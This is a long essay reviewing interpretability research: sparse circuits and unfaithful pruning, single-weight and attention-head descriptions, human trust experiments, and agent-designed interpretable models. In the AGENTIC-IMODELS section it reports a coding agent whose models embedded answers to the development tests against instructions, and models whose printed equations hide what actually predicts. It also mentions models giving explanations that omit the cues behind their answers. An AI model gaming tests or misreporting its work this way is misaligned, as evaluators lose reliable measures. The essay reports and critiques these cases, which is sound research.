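Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but also makes it worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues improved both readability and performance by making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. This worked because training had more places to put each connection and fewer connections had to share a neuron. But they have had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Chinchilla has 70 billion weights.

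Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better software could narrow the gap, but today's chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so randomly scattered zeros save them little work. The researchers don't expect sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency or reach the abilities of the best models. A post about the method, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes having to train a new model as a drawback that the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

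For that reason they also tried using a sparse model to interpret a dense one. They took an existing small dense model and trained a sparse model alongside it, together with "bridges" that convert the activity of one into the activity of the other. Using code with a double quotation mark, they changed the relevant channel in the sparse model to its value for a single mark and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to output a single mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. These are early results on a four-layer model, but they suggest that a sparse model can reveal something about a dense one.

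Weight-sparse training is one of several attempts to build models that are easier to read. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* also covers methods that make the features or the attention sparse, and others that change a network's basic operations.

### Pruning can create a circuit

A circuit can do a task well without being what the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar sparse models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that they have smaller circuits than dense models. Drori then used the pruning algorithm to look for a circuit that did an absurd task. Given a sentence that began with "when", a name and an action, the circuit had to continue with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A circuit for the sensible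 version, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes.

The model presumably had no mechanism for the absurd task, so the pruning must have made one. One commenter on Drori's post suggested that this can happen because many parts of a network normally cancel each other out, so an algorithm that is free to choose which ones to delete can produce almost any result.

Drori also tested whether circuits behave like the full model on new kinds of input. The task was to predict the pronoun in sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where it refers to the first name. Drori pruned a model using only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can do well on these by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability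 of 81% in such sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second method. Yet many of the 77 pruning runs that met the accuracy standard produced circuits that were almost always wrong on these sentences.

Like the one-line rule for the clinic's network, these circuits have high fidelity on the cases used to find them but are not faithful.

It is unclear how far this criticism applies to OpenAI's circuits. Drori set deleted parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average. Drori thinks averages may give more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". The bracket circuit also led to correct predictions about the full model, which would be unlikely if the circuit didn't reflect how the model works. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't pass the strictest available test of faithfulness. Drori's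 results are evidence against the pruning method, but they don't settle whether sparse training itself is a good idea.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Pruning starts with a task, so it can't describe the parts of a model that no chosen task uses. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started with single weights instead and asked when each one matters:

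1. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most.
2. They gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python tests that might describe them. One test, for example, was whether the current token is "import" or "from".
3. They set the weight to zero everywhere except where the test was true, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. Then they did the opposite and restored the weight only where the test was false.
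4. They accepted the best test if it repaired at least 75% of the damage and its opposite repaired no more than 25%. The test also had to be true at no more than half of all positions, to rule out descriptions such as "always".

Suppose removing a weight raises the model's error by 40 units. If restoring it where the test is true reduces the increase to 5, the test accounts for 35 of the 40 units, or 88%. If restoring it everywhere else only reduces the increase to 36, the opposite test accounts for 4 units, or 10%, and the original test would pass.

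A description can fit the text it came from by luck, so the researchers repeated the scoring on new text. The strictest version of this test required a weight to reliably score well across ten new samples.

| Model | Nonzero weights explained, one new sample | Nonzero weights explained, ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (code) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
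| Drori's dense model (stories) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model (general text) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches neither column. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because they have the same design and training text. This comparison supports the claim that sparsity makes individual weights easier to explain. But about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of all parameters in these models can be explained, but they are counting the zero weights, which do nothing and need no explanation.

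The true share may be higher than reported. The tests mostly cover one token and its neighbours, and can't easily express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". The result also depends on which language model writes the tests. Switching to a different one changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

An accepted test identifies when a weight matters but not what it contributes, so knowing that a weight matters at "import" isn't enough to predict what the model will output next. The full description would also be very long. At three lines per test, a model with 50,000 nonzero weights would need 150,000 lines of code, and writing 100 candidate tests for each weight would mean writing five million.

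### Attention heads rewritten as programs

Larger parts need fewer descriptions, and Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, wrote one for each attention head. They worked with ordinary dense models that other people had trained: BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and a version of Llama with about three billion weights. A language model wrote a Python program for each head as follows:

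1. The researchers ran the model on simple children's stories and recorded how much attention the head paid to each token.
2. They sent a summary of these patterns to a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for a program that takes a sentence and predicts the head's attention.
3. They scored the program on its overlap with the real pattern, showed the language model its best and worst cases, and let it revise the program once.
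4. They pooled the programs and gave each head whichever one fitted it best, even if the language model had written it for another head.

The overlap is the sum of the smaller of the real and predicted values for each pair of tokens, divided by the sum of the larger values. A very crude program can get a moderate score on this measure. If a head gives three tokens 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of its attention, and a program predicts that all of it goes to the first, the overlap is 0.7 divided by 1.3, or 54%.

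The paper's main text gives an average overlap of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama, but its appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. BERT was harder to describe, perhaps because its heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. For 96% of GPT-2's heads, the program the language model wrote for that head did worse than one it wrote for another head. All 1,664 programs together cost about $150, or nine cents each, whereas the work on Chinchilla took months.

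Hayes and colleagues then replaced the models' attention patterns with the programs, starting with the programs that fit best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so a 16% rise is like going from choosing among 10 equally likely tokens to choosing among 11.6. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, the researchers could replace 30 to 40% of the heads without a significant loss of accuracy. But they used only 200 questions from each set, so a drop of several percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

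Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method can almost completely capture what up to 30 to 40% of heads do. Their comparison with deletion makes this doubtful. On the multiple-choice questions, deleting heads worked about as well as replacing them with programs until roughly half the heads in GPT-2 and a third of those in TinyLlama were gone. Many of the best-fitting heads mostly attend to the first token and contribute little, so a program that replaces one has little to reproduce. The perplexity results are more encouraging, since programs did better than deletion at every level in GPT-2 and Llama. Replacing only 5 to 10% of heads with programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000%.

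The programs also describe only where a head attends. The original weights still determine what it copies, and the MLPs are unchanged. Of GPT-2's roughly 124 million weights, about 14 million determine where its heads attend, so replacing a quarter of the heads replaces about 3% of the model. Some programs may also rely on trained networks, because the language model writing them could use spaCy, a library for analysing sentences that often uses such networks. A line that uses spaCy to find the subject of a verb is easy to read because, like "ranks political posts first", it leaves the hard part to something else.

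### Parts of a model and the whole

None of this amounts to a short description of a whole language model.

| Description | What it covers | How well it matches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's letter choice | 45 of 5,200 parts, for one step of one task | Well on ordinary questions, partly with random labels | Months, according to Hendrycks and Hiscott |
| Quotation circuit | 12 nodes, for one task | Close to perfect on that task | About a day to interpret, plus 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing |
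| Single weights | When each weight matters | Reliable for 15% of nonzero weights in the best model | Up to 100 candidate tests per weight |
| Attention programs | Where heads look | 69 to 79% average overlap in three models | About $150 for four models |

The most accurate descriptions cover only small parts of a model, and broader ones give less detail about each part. Researchers also can't get a readable description of a whole model by combining the accurate ones. Suppose a sparse model has 10 million nonzero weights and each circuit accounts for ten that no other circuit uses. A full description would need a million circuits, which would take one person about 4,000 years at one working day per circuit. Automation could make this practical, as the attention programs suggest, but the result would still be far too long for anyone to follow.

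The description would be shorter if models reused a few mechanisms. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that similar circuits appear in sparse and dense models of all sizes. They would like to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, to find out which circuits to look for. They also accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Hendrycks and Hiscott argued something similar from the size of the files.

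A short description may be easier to find for models in general than for any particular model. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a theory of simple mathematical laws, for example about how performance improves as models grow. These laws describe training and broad averages, so they could help an engineer plan a model without helping a user predict how it will answer a particular question.

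Gao and colleagues also suggest the narrower goal of training a sparse model with bridges to a leading dense model only on text that matters for safety, such as cases of deception or refusal. This would leave most of the dense model unread but might be enough for an audit. Auditors would need to test the resulting circuit on cases unlike those used to find it, because Drori's pronoun circuits looked right until the names changed.

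## Whether people who can predict a model trust it more wisely

Anyone who has read the circuit for closing quotation marks can predict how the model will close the next quotation. Supporters of readable models usually want more than prediction. Rudin and colleagues, for example, say that an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it. Researchers have tested parts of that claim on several thousand volunteers, who were better at predicting simple, readable models than at judging when to rely on them.

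### Trust that depends on whether the model is right

People's trust in a model is warranted if their reliance on it tracks whether the model is in fact right, or fit for the task. How often they follow it is a poor measure of this. Suppose the clinic's points score makes the right prediction for 80 patients in 100, and three receptionists treat it differently:

| Receptionist | Predictions overridden | Of these, how many were wrong | Correct predictions in the end |
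|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every prediction | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Overrides at random | 20 | 4 | 68 |
| Overrides with good judgement | 20 | 12 | 84 |

The last two receptionists rely on the score equally often, but only one relies on it more when it is right. Following every prediction gives better results than overriding at random, so it is sensible for someone who can't tell good predictions from bad ones.

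Experiments on readable models measure three outcomes that are easy to run together:

- whether people can predict what the model will output
- whether they follow its advice when it is better than their own judgement
- whether they notice when it is badly wrong and give a better answer themselves.

Someone can be good at predicting what a model will do and bad at judging when to trust it, or the reverse. Being able to predict what a stopped clock will show, for example, doesn't help anyone tell the time.

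### Working through a tree, a formula and a network

Slack and colleagues, who gave the example of the defence lawyer, tested only whether people can predict a model. Slack and colleagues asked 1,000 people online to work out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network, all trained on artificial data. For the tree, participants followed a diagram. For the other two, they filled in a worksheet that listed every multiplication and addition. They then saw the same input with one number changed and had to give the new output. These are the results for the 930 people who said they had done their best and who passed a simple addition test:

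| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Changed input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

Each question had two possible answers, so people who guessed would be right 50% of the time on each input and 25% of the time on both. The 54% for the network on changed inputs isn't clearly better than guessing. If everyone who couldn't work out the answer guessed, the network's 60% on original inputs means that only about 20% of people worked it out, compared with 27% for the logistic regression and 54% for the tree.

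Most people in this study probably didn't complete the network's worksheet without a mistake. The worksheet was like the calculation for the clinic's small network, but longer. So even when a person could work through a model in principle, most people may get it wrong in practice.

People took longer as the number of steps grew. With trees, they also made more mistakes on longer paths. Accuracy on the other two models showed no clear trend, perhaps because their step counts varied too little. In a step count, comparing two numbers counts the same as multiplying −85 by −2.42. Comparing is easier, which may be part of the reason people did better with trees.

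The kind of complexity also affects how easily people can use a description. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote rules about imaginary aliens' food preferences and matching rules about their medicines, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They varied the size of the rule sets, how often a condition was repeated, and how many new concepts the reader had to learn. For example, a rule set might define a "settled" alien as one that is calm, or that is nodding in sunny weather, and then use that term in other rules. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether it would still be right after one fact changed. On all three tasks, new concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did. The number of words in a rule set is therefore a poor guide to how easily people can use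 it.

### Feeds that people can predict without seeing the code

Readers don't have to learn a concept they already have. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available*, argue that this makes it possible to predict even very complicated algorithms. In their theory, people can accurately predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three criteria:

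- It is available, meaning that its underlying concept readily comes to mind.
- It is compact, meaning that its behaviour amounts to a single idea. Several features can count as one idea if people already group them together, as they do with likes and views under "engagement".
- It is aligned, meaning that it applies the concept to particular cases as the person would.

They tested the theory on 1,250 people with 25 ways of ranking political posts from Twitter/X, each shown to about 50 people. The researchers didn't tell anyone how the ranking worked. Participants studied a ranked feed, practised on pairs of posts with feedback, and then predicted which post in each new pair the algorithm would rank higher. Someone who guessed would be right half the time. The table gives some examples, with the range of accuracy for the group each belongs to:

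| What the feed puts first | How it scores posts | Criterion it fails | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likes | Simple count | None | 79.6% or more |
| Most toxic posts | Deep-learning model | None | 79.6% or more |
| Best writing | The language model GPT-4o | None | 79.6% or more |
| Most first-person pronouns | Simple count | Available | 61.6% or less |
| Most commas, as a share of punctuation | Simple count | Available | 61.6% or less |
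| Best or worst writing, depending on the number of likes | GPT-4o and a count | Compact | 61.6% or less |
| Most likes, with random noise added | Count and random numbers | Aligned | 61.6% or less |

Five of the algorithms met all three criteria, and people predicted them with an average accuracy of 85%, compared with 54% for the other 20. Popowski and colleagues found no significant benefit from meeting only one or two criteria.

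The gap is large, but the test was fairly easy. Each pair contained posts that the algorithm ranked very differently, so 85% doesn't show how well people would do with two similar posts. The researchers also decided themselves which criteria each algorithm met, and they admit that some of the failing algorithms were contrived. The claim about alignment is close to true by definition, since someone who recognises an algorithm's concept and applies it as the algorithm does will predict the algorithm correctly. The more informative finding is that people often failed to think of an unfamiliar concept, even after practising with feedback.

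People could also predict a feed for the wrong reason. One participant always chose the post with fewer words and was right 87% of the time, although the feed ranked posts by a ratio based on likes, retweets and views. Two others scored almost perfectly on the feed that counted first-person pronouns by ranking posts of a certain age lower. In the feed that put the most-liked posts first, ranking by replies would have given the right answer for every pair. Like the clinic's one-line rule, these descriptions had high fidelity on the cases tested but were not faithful. Someone who relied on one could make wrong predictions if the company showed a different mix of posts.

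### When simple code helps

These results are evidence against using a program's simplicity to measure how well people can predict it. People predicted the feed that used GPT-4o to judge writing far better than the one that counted commas, even though GPT-4o is an enormous network and counting commas takes only a few lines of code.

However, the participants had to discover each rule for themselves, and most had trouble finding the rule rather than applying it. If they had been told that a feed put the posts with the most commas first, they could have predicted it by counting. The experiment gives some support for this, because people whose description completely matched the rule were right 97.5% of the time, compared with 55% for people whose description was completely wrong. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants found a description that matched completely or closely, and 125 of those 133 had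 one of the five algorithms that met all the criteria.

Simple code is still valuable if its owner publishes it. CORELS's three rules for predicting arrests are easy to apply once a defendant has read them, but the defendant might never guess them from a list of past predictions. For a feed that relies on a language model, publishing the code would help much less, and users can do well with a phrase such as "the best-written posts come first". (As with the feed that ranks political posts first, engineers couldn't run that phrase in place of the model.)

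The phrase works less well in borderline cases. Popowski and colleagues give the example of a feed that ranks posts by engagement but moves inappropriate ones down. That description may be enough for someone browsing for entertainment, but someone who wants to post about past self-harm and find others who are recovering needs to know exactly what the algorithm treats as inappropriate. They also point out that predicting an algorithm's behaviour differs from detecting its errors, which often requires some understanding of how the algorithm works internally. They start from the idea that people trust algorithms more when they can predict them, but they didn't test whether participants trusted these feeds or were right to.

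### Pricing apartments with a model

The most direct evidence on trust comes from four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate, with a model's help, what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, distance from the subway, and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms.

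The researchers randomly varied how they presented the model. Some people had a small model that used two of the facts, and others had a larger one that used all eight. About half of each group saw the model's weights. In the first two experiments, another group had no model. The researchers had built the two models to give the same rounded price for each ordinary apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from the presentation.

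The small model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, it predicts $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.0 million. In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

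People who saw the small model's weights predicted it best. People who saw all eight of the larger model's weights did worst, even compared with those who saw no weights and had learned only from the practice examples. The worst group's average error was $129,000 larger than the best group's. Showing people a readable formula can therefore make a model harder to predict if the formula contains more than they can use.

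Although people could predict the small model, they did not follow it significantly more closely than people followed the larger model with hidden weights. Following it more closely would have helped them, because its prices for ordinary apartments were more accurate than their own. All the groups with a model did better than the group without one, and those groups' average errors differed by at most $16,000, or about 1% of the average price.

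People who saw the small model's weights said they were slightly more confident in it than people with the larger, hidden model were in theirs, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow it more closely. The difference in confidence was no longer significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

Another experiment measured reliance by weight of advice, which is how far people move their own estimate toward the model's. Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees the model's figure of $1 million and changes the estimate to $900,000 has moved halfway, for a weight of 0.5. The group averages ran from 0.55 to 0.64. Both groups that saw the model's weights were at the top of this range, but the planned comparison between the small readable model and the larger hidden one again showed no significant difference, though a small effect remains possible.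 People gave about the same weight to predictions that the researchers attributed to a human expert.

### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The last two apartments in the first experiment were unusual, and the model valued both far too highly. The researchers invented one of them, a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, which the small model valued at $1,516,000. Anyone who saw the model's weights could work out that the second and third bathrooms added $700,000, and that the model would value the same space with one bathroom at $816,000. Yet people who saw these weights estimated the apartment's value at $1.48 million on average, almost the same as the model's valuation, which their screens rounded to $1.5 million. People who saw no weights gave estimates further from the model's.

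The other unusual apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, sold for $649,000, but the small model predicted $1,190,000. People who saw a model's weights gave less accurate estimates than people who didn't, although the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved away from the model's prediction. People with no model gave the most accurate estimates.

In these cases, people in the small-model groups were like the receptionist who knows that a patient has just broken a leg. They could see a fact that the model ignored, the number of bedrooms. Those who saw the model's weights corrected it less well than those who didn't, which is the opposite of what we would expect if readable models help people adjust for missing facts, as Rudin argues.

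Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not expected this, and used the later experiments to look for the reason:

| Participants | What the researchers changed | Were people who saw the weights worse at correcting the model? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | First version, with New York prices | Yes, most clearly for the invented apartment |
| 750 | Prices a tenth as high, close to the US median | Yes, most clearly for the invented apartment |
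| 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No |
| 800 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction, and half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no with it |

The researchers suggest two causes. One is information overload, with the weights drawing attention away from the apartment itself. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimate while looking at their guess of the model's prediction. Those who had seen the small model's weights guessed its prediction accurately, so for the unusual apartments the guess they were looking at was too high. The others assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so their guess was lower and closer to a sensible estimate.

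The experiment with 800 people separated these causes by removing the guess. The gap remained, so anchoring on a guess can't fully explain it. The gap disappeared when a message in red pointed out the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which supports the idea that people who saw the weights had failed to notice it.

The experiment is weaker evidence that overload kept people from noticing. It used only the small model, and two weights and a constant are not much to read. People may instead have looked less carefully because a visible calculation made the price seem justified, and a warning would correct that too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't record how people reached their answers. Less detail isn't always better. Lage and colleagues cite a study of a recommendation system in which people needed complete explanations to form an accurate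 picture of how the system worked.

Once the warning had made people notice the strange layout, those who could see the model's weights, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, corrected the model about as well as those who couldn't. This is another awkward result for supporters of readable models.

Visible weights did help the researchers. They saw from the formula that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and used this to design the invented apartments. They were looking for a fault and had time to study the model, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. The doctors who noticed that asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients were also inspecting a model, not deciding whether to admit someone. Readable models may therefore help much more when somebody examines them before use than when a user glances at them during a decision.

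### Whether professionals would do better

Most of this evidence comes from members of the public who spent less than an hour on an unfamiliar task. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, by Doshi-Velez and Kim, treats such experiments as a substitute for a better test, in which a system's intended users do their real work with it. *Explainable AI*, a review of interpretability methods, explains that the simpler experiments can use any participants because they test the general quality of an explanation. *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* recommends testing medical AI with doctors performing diagnoses.

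Professionals have several advantages over these volunteers. An estate agent would probably notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment without a warning. Experts also have more concepts to draw on. Popowski and colleagues point out that a doctor may see a cluster of symptoms as one disorder where other people see a list, so an algorithm that is too complicated for most patients may be compact for a doctor. Professionals also have more reason to take care. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid each participant a fixed fee of $1.00 to $2.50, regardless of how accurate their estimates were.

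Expertise doesn't prevent misplaced trust, though. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and co-authors, which found that data scientists over-trusted and misused two interpretability tools. One of the tools builds generalized additive models, the kind that revealed the asthma pattern. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical decision-support systems, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the systems too much. Short or missing explanations avoided this but reduced trust. We would expect this pattern if explanations change how much people rely on a system without helping them tell its good advice from its bad.

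The Dane County trial tested judges on real cases. Those who could see the Public Safety Assessment, a readable score, agreed with it somewhat more often but showed no clear sign of following it more wisely.

A short experiment can't show how years of use would change people's trust in a model. People tend to trust a model less after they see it make a mistake, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put the unusual apartments last in the test to keep any such loss of trust from affecting the other answers. In a real job, people would see mistakes from time to time and could learn which kinds of case the model gets wrong, but only if they find out what happened. A doctor may eventually learn that a patient had a disease the model missed, but a lender who refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid the loan.

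Using a model for a long time could also make people worse at checking it. In a small preliminary experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate each apartment's price before showing them the model's prediction. After a few apartments, people who had seen the small model's weights gave first estimates closer to the model's than other people did. The researchers suspect that these people had absorbed the formula. This would improve their estimates for ordinary apartments, but an estate agent who had learned to add $350,000 for every bathroom would make the same mistake as the model about a three-bathroom apartment, and could no longer check the model independently.

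Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest some precautions, which they say still need testing. An organisation could ask people for their own judgement before they see the model, warn them when a case is unusual, and hide the model's workings until someone asks for them. Asking for a judgement first takes extra time and may protect less against mistakes people have already learned from the model. A warning requires a way to detect unusual cases, and may miss a patient's broken leg if nobody has recorded it.

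They also give reasons to prefer readable models regardless of how well people use them in the moment. Officials can check that a model used in court doesn't rely on race, and analysts can find faults in it. People may also be more willing to use a model they understand. That could matter a great deal, because for ordinary apartments, people with a model gave better estimates than people without one, whether or not they could see how it worked.

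A court could test whether readability itself helps its judges by adding a third group to a trial like the one in Dane County. Some judges would see the score with the factors behind it, some the score alone, and some neither. The researchers would need to look separately at cases where the score leaves out something important, because an average over mostly ordinary cases could hide the mistakes that readable models are supposed to help people catch.

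## Language models as writers and readers of descriptions

Most of the volunteers who worked through a very small network by hand probably made at least one mistake. A language model can take in far more text than a person, and in one recent test, one received about 125,000 weights in a single prompt. A description too long for a person may therefore be short enough for a language model, perhaps even the 150,000 lines of Python tests it might take to describe a sparse model's weights. Language models can also write descriptions cheaply, as they did for attention heads.

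When a language model reads the description, the description no longer has to be short, but it does have to be in a form the language model can use. A person who wants to know something gets the language model's answer instead of working it out. A system that only a machine can follow isn't simulatable in Lipton's sense, though it can be in the looser sense of the newer tests.

### Inventing models for a machine to read

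AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks with little supervision, now do some of the work of data analysts. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, argue that these agents need interpretable models designed for them, because existing ones often present their workings in charts meant for people. They set a coding agent to invent such models:

1. The agent edits a Python program that defines a type of model, including how it learns from a table, how it predicts, and how it prints itself as text.
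2. Software fits the model to 65 tables of data and ranks its accuracy against that of other models.
3. A language model, usually GPT-4o, reads only the printed text and answers questions about the model. The share of correct answers is the interpretability score.
4. The agent looks at both scores and tries another idea, typically for 50 to 200 rounds.

The researchers wrote 200 tests of six kinds:

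| What the question is about | Tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs matter | 32 | Which input has the largest effect? |
| The output for one case | 43 | What does the model predict for these values? |
| The effect of a change | 32 | How much does the prediction rise if this input rises by 1? |
| Working backwards | 28 | What value of this input would give a certain prediction? |
| The model's structure | 28 | Can the model be calculated in ten operations or fewer? |
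| Complicated functions | 37 | What does the model predict when the effect of an input changes at a threshold? |

The tests include the questions that the defence lawyer wanted to ask about a client's risk score. For each test, the model first learns from artificial data and might then print y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01. If the question is what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0, the right answer is 5.97.

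The coding agent worked with 43 of the tests, chosen at random. The researchers kept back the other 157 to find out whether the models were readable in general or only on the questions the agent had seen.

Singh and colleagues compared 467 new models, produced in nine runs, with 16 existing ones. Average rank ranges from 0, for a model that is the most accurate on every table, to 1, for one that is the least accurate on every table.

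| Model | Average rank for accuracy | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (existing) | 0.16 | 17% |
| HingeEBM (new) | 0.19 | 71% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline (new) | 0.36 | 80% |
| SparseSignedBasisPursuit (new) | 0.48 | 76% |
| Tree with four endpoints (new) | 0.59 | 71% |

Ordinary linear regression, the most readable of the existing models, passed 69% of the held-out tests but ranked 0.60 or worse for accuracy. Some new models beat it on both readability and accuracy.

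They also helped agents analyse data. Four agents analysed 13 datasets with and without a package of ten new models, and GPT-4o marked the results against analyses by human experts. With the package, the weakest agent's average mark rose from 4.4 to 7.5 out of 10, and the strongest agent's rose from 8.1 to 8.7.

The interpretability score depends on which language model reads the printed text. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4o, HingeEBM's score fell to 50%, and the scores of TabPFN and the standard explainable boosting machine (EBM) fell to about zero. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the printed text lacked the necessary information, while GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly. Scores from the two language models still had a correlation of 0.83. Singh and colleagues did not test any of the scored models with people, and they acknowledge that the scores may not reflect how readable those models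 are to them.

### A simple equation with a hidden model behind it

HingeEBM seems to be almost as accurate as TabPFN and far easier to read, but its printed equation isn't the whole model. HingeEBM first fits a formula made of straight-line segments. If enough variation remains unexplained, it then fits an EBM to the errors. It predicts with both parts but prints only a simplified version of the formula.

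Singh and colleagues give an example with artificial data in which the outcome rises by 1.5 per unit of x₂ when x₂ is above zero, but by only 0.3 per unit when it is below. HingeEBM printed y = 1.97x₀ + 0.52x₁ + 1.54x₂ − 0.12, with a single slope for x₂. When x₂ is −2 and the other inputs are 0, the equation gives −3.2, but the true value is −0.6. The model's prediction should be much closer to −0.6 because the hidden EBM captures the change in slope. A reader who relied on the equation would therefore mispredict the model's output in such cases. The printed text also gives the model's type as "Ridge Regression", which is a different method.

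At least three more of the ten models the researchers highlight, including TeacherStudentRuleSpline, display something simpler than what they use to predict. They look like interpretable models but are black boxes with post-hoc explanations, which Rudin wants to avoid. The tests can miss this because some of them score answers against the function that generated the data, not against the fitted model.

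SparseSignedBasisPursuit is a fairer example of progress than HingeEBM, because nothing in its description suggests that part of the model is hidden. It is more accurate than linear regression and slightly easier for GPT-4o to read, but the improvement is smaller than HingeEBM's apparent improvement.

Other models exploited the tests more openly. Their printed text contained answers to the 43 development questions, which the researchers had told the agent not to include. The researchers noticed this because these models did well on the development tests and much worse on the held-out ones.

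### Readers that already know the answer

GPT-4o couldn't answer these questions from general knowledge, because the data were artificial and the inputs had names like x₀. Tests on real tasks don't rule this out. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, from September 2026, repeats and extends experiments in which a language model, the simulator, reads explanations of a text classifier and predicts the classifier's labels.

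One classifier sorted short biographies by occupation. For the label "dentist", one explanation method listed words such as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", which are obviously relevant. Another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against the label. With either explanation, simulators scored 71.2% on average when choosing between dentist, physician and surgeon. A simulator can ignore the explanation and infer the occupation from the biography.

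Simulators did well even without explanations. Half the test cases were ones the classifier had got wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 50%. Yet simulators given only the task and the label names scored above 70% on several datasets, which means they must have made the same mistake as the classifier in at least 40% of the cases it got wrong. Explanations improved the scores, but usually only a little.

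Earlier researchers had tried to prevent this by replacing the label names with codes such as Class_0 and Class_1, so that a simulator has to work out from examples and explanations what each code stands for. The paper tested this remedy with an explanation that linked Class_0 to the concept "surgeon" but deliberately included nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons. This explanation gave away the meaning of the code, and it outscored every real explanation method. Hiding the word "surgeon" wouldn't solve the problem, because a synonym would give the code away too.

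The paper recommends several changes:

- Include more cases that the classifier gets wrong, since the true label is no help in predicting those.
- Always compare explanations with one that only leaks the labels.
- Report results separately for several simulators, preferably capable ones, and repeat the tests often enough for stable results.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't easily solve from what it already knows.

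The results give the last point some support, because explanations helped most when the labels were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. The simulators had at most 15 billion weights and answered without reasoning first, so more capable ones might make better use of explanations. They might also be better at the task without explanations.

### Asking a model for its own reasons

A language model can also describe itself by giving a reason for its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and co-authors tested such reasons by adding cues, such as a suggested answer, to questions. They found that some explanations left out the cue that had influenced the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that such cues influence newer models less, so this test now detects fewer of these omissions.

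Counterfactual tests check whether a model's stated reason predicts its answers to altered questions. In 2023, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* measured how often readers who had seen an explanation correctly predicted those answers. It did not compare them with readers who hadn't seen one, so its scores can't show how much the explanations helped. Results up to 2025 were mixed. Mayne and colleagues cite one 2025 study in which larger models gave more faithful explanations and another in which they gave less faithful ones.

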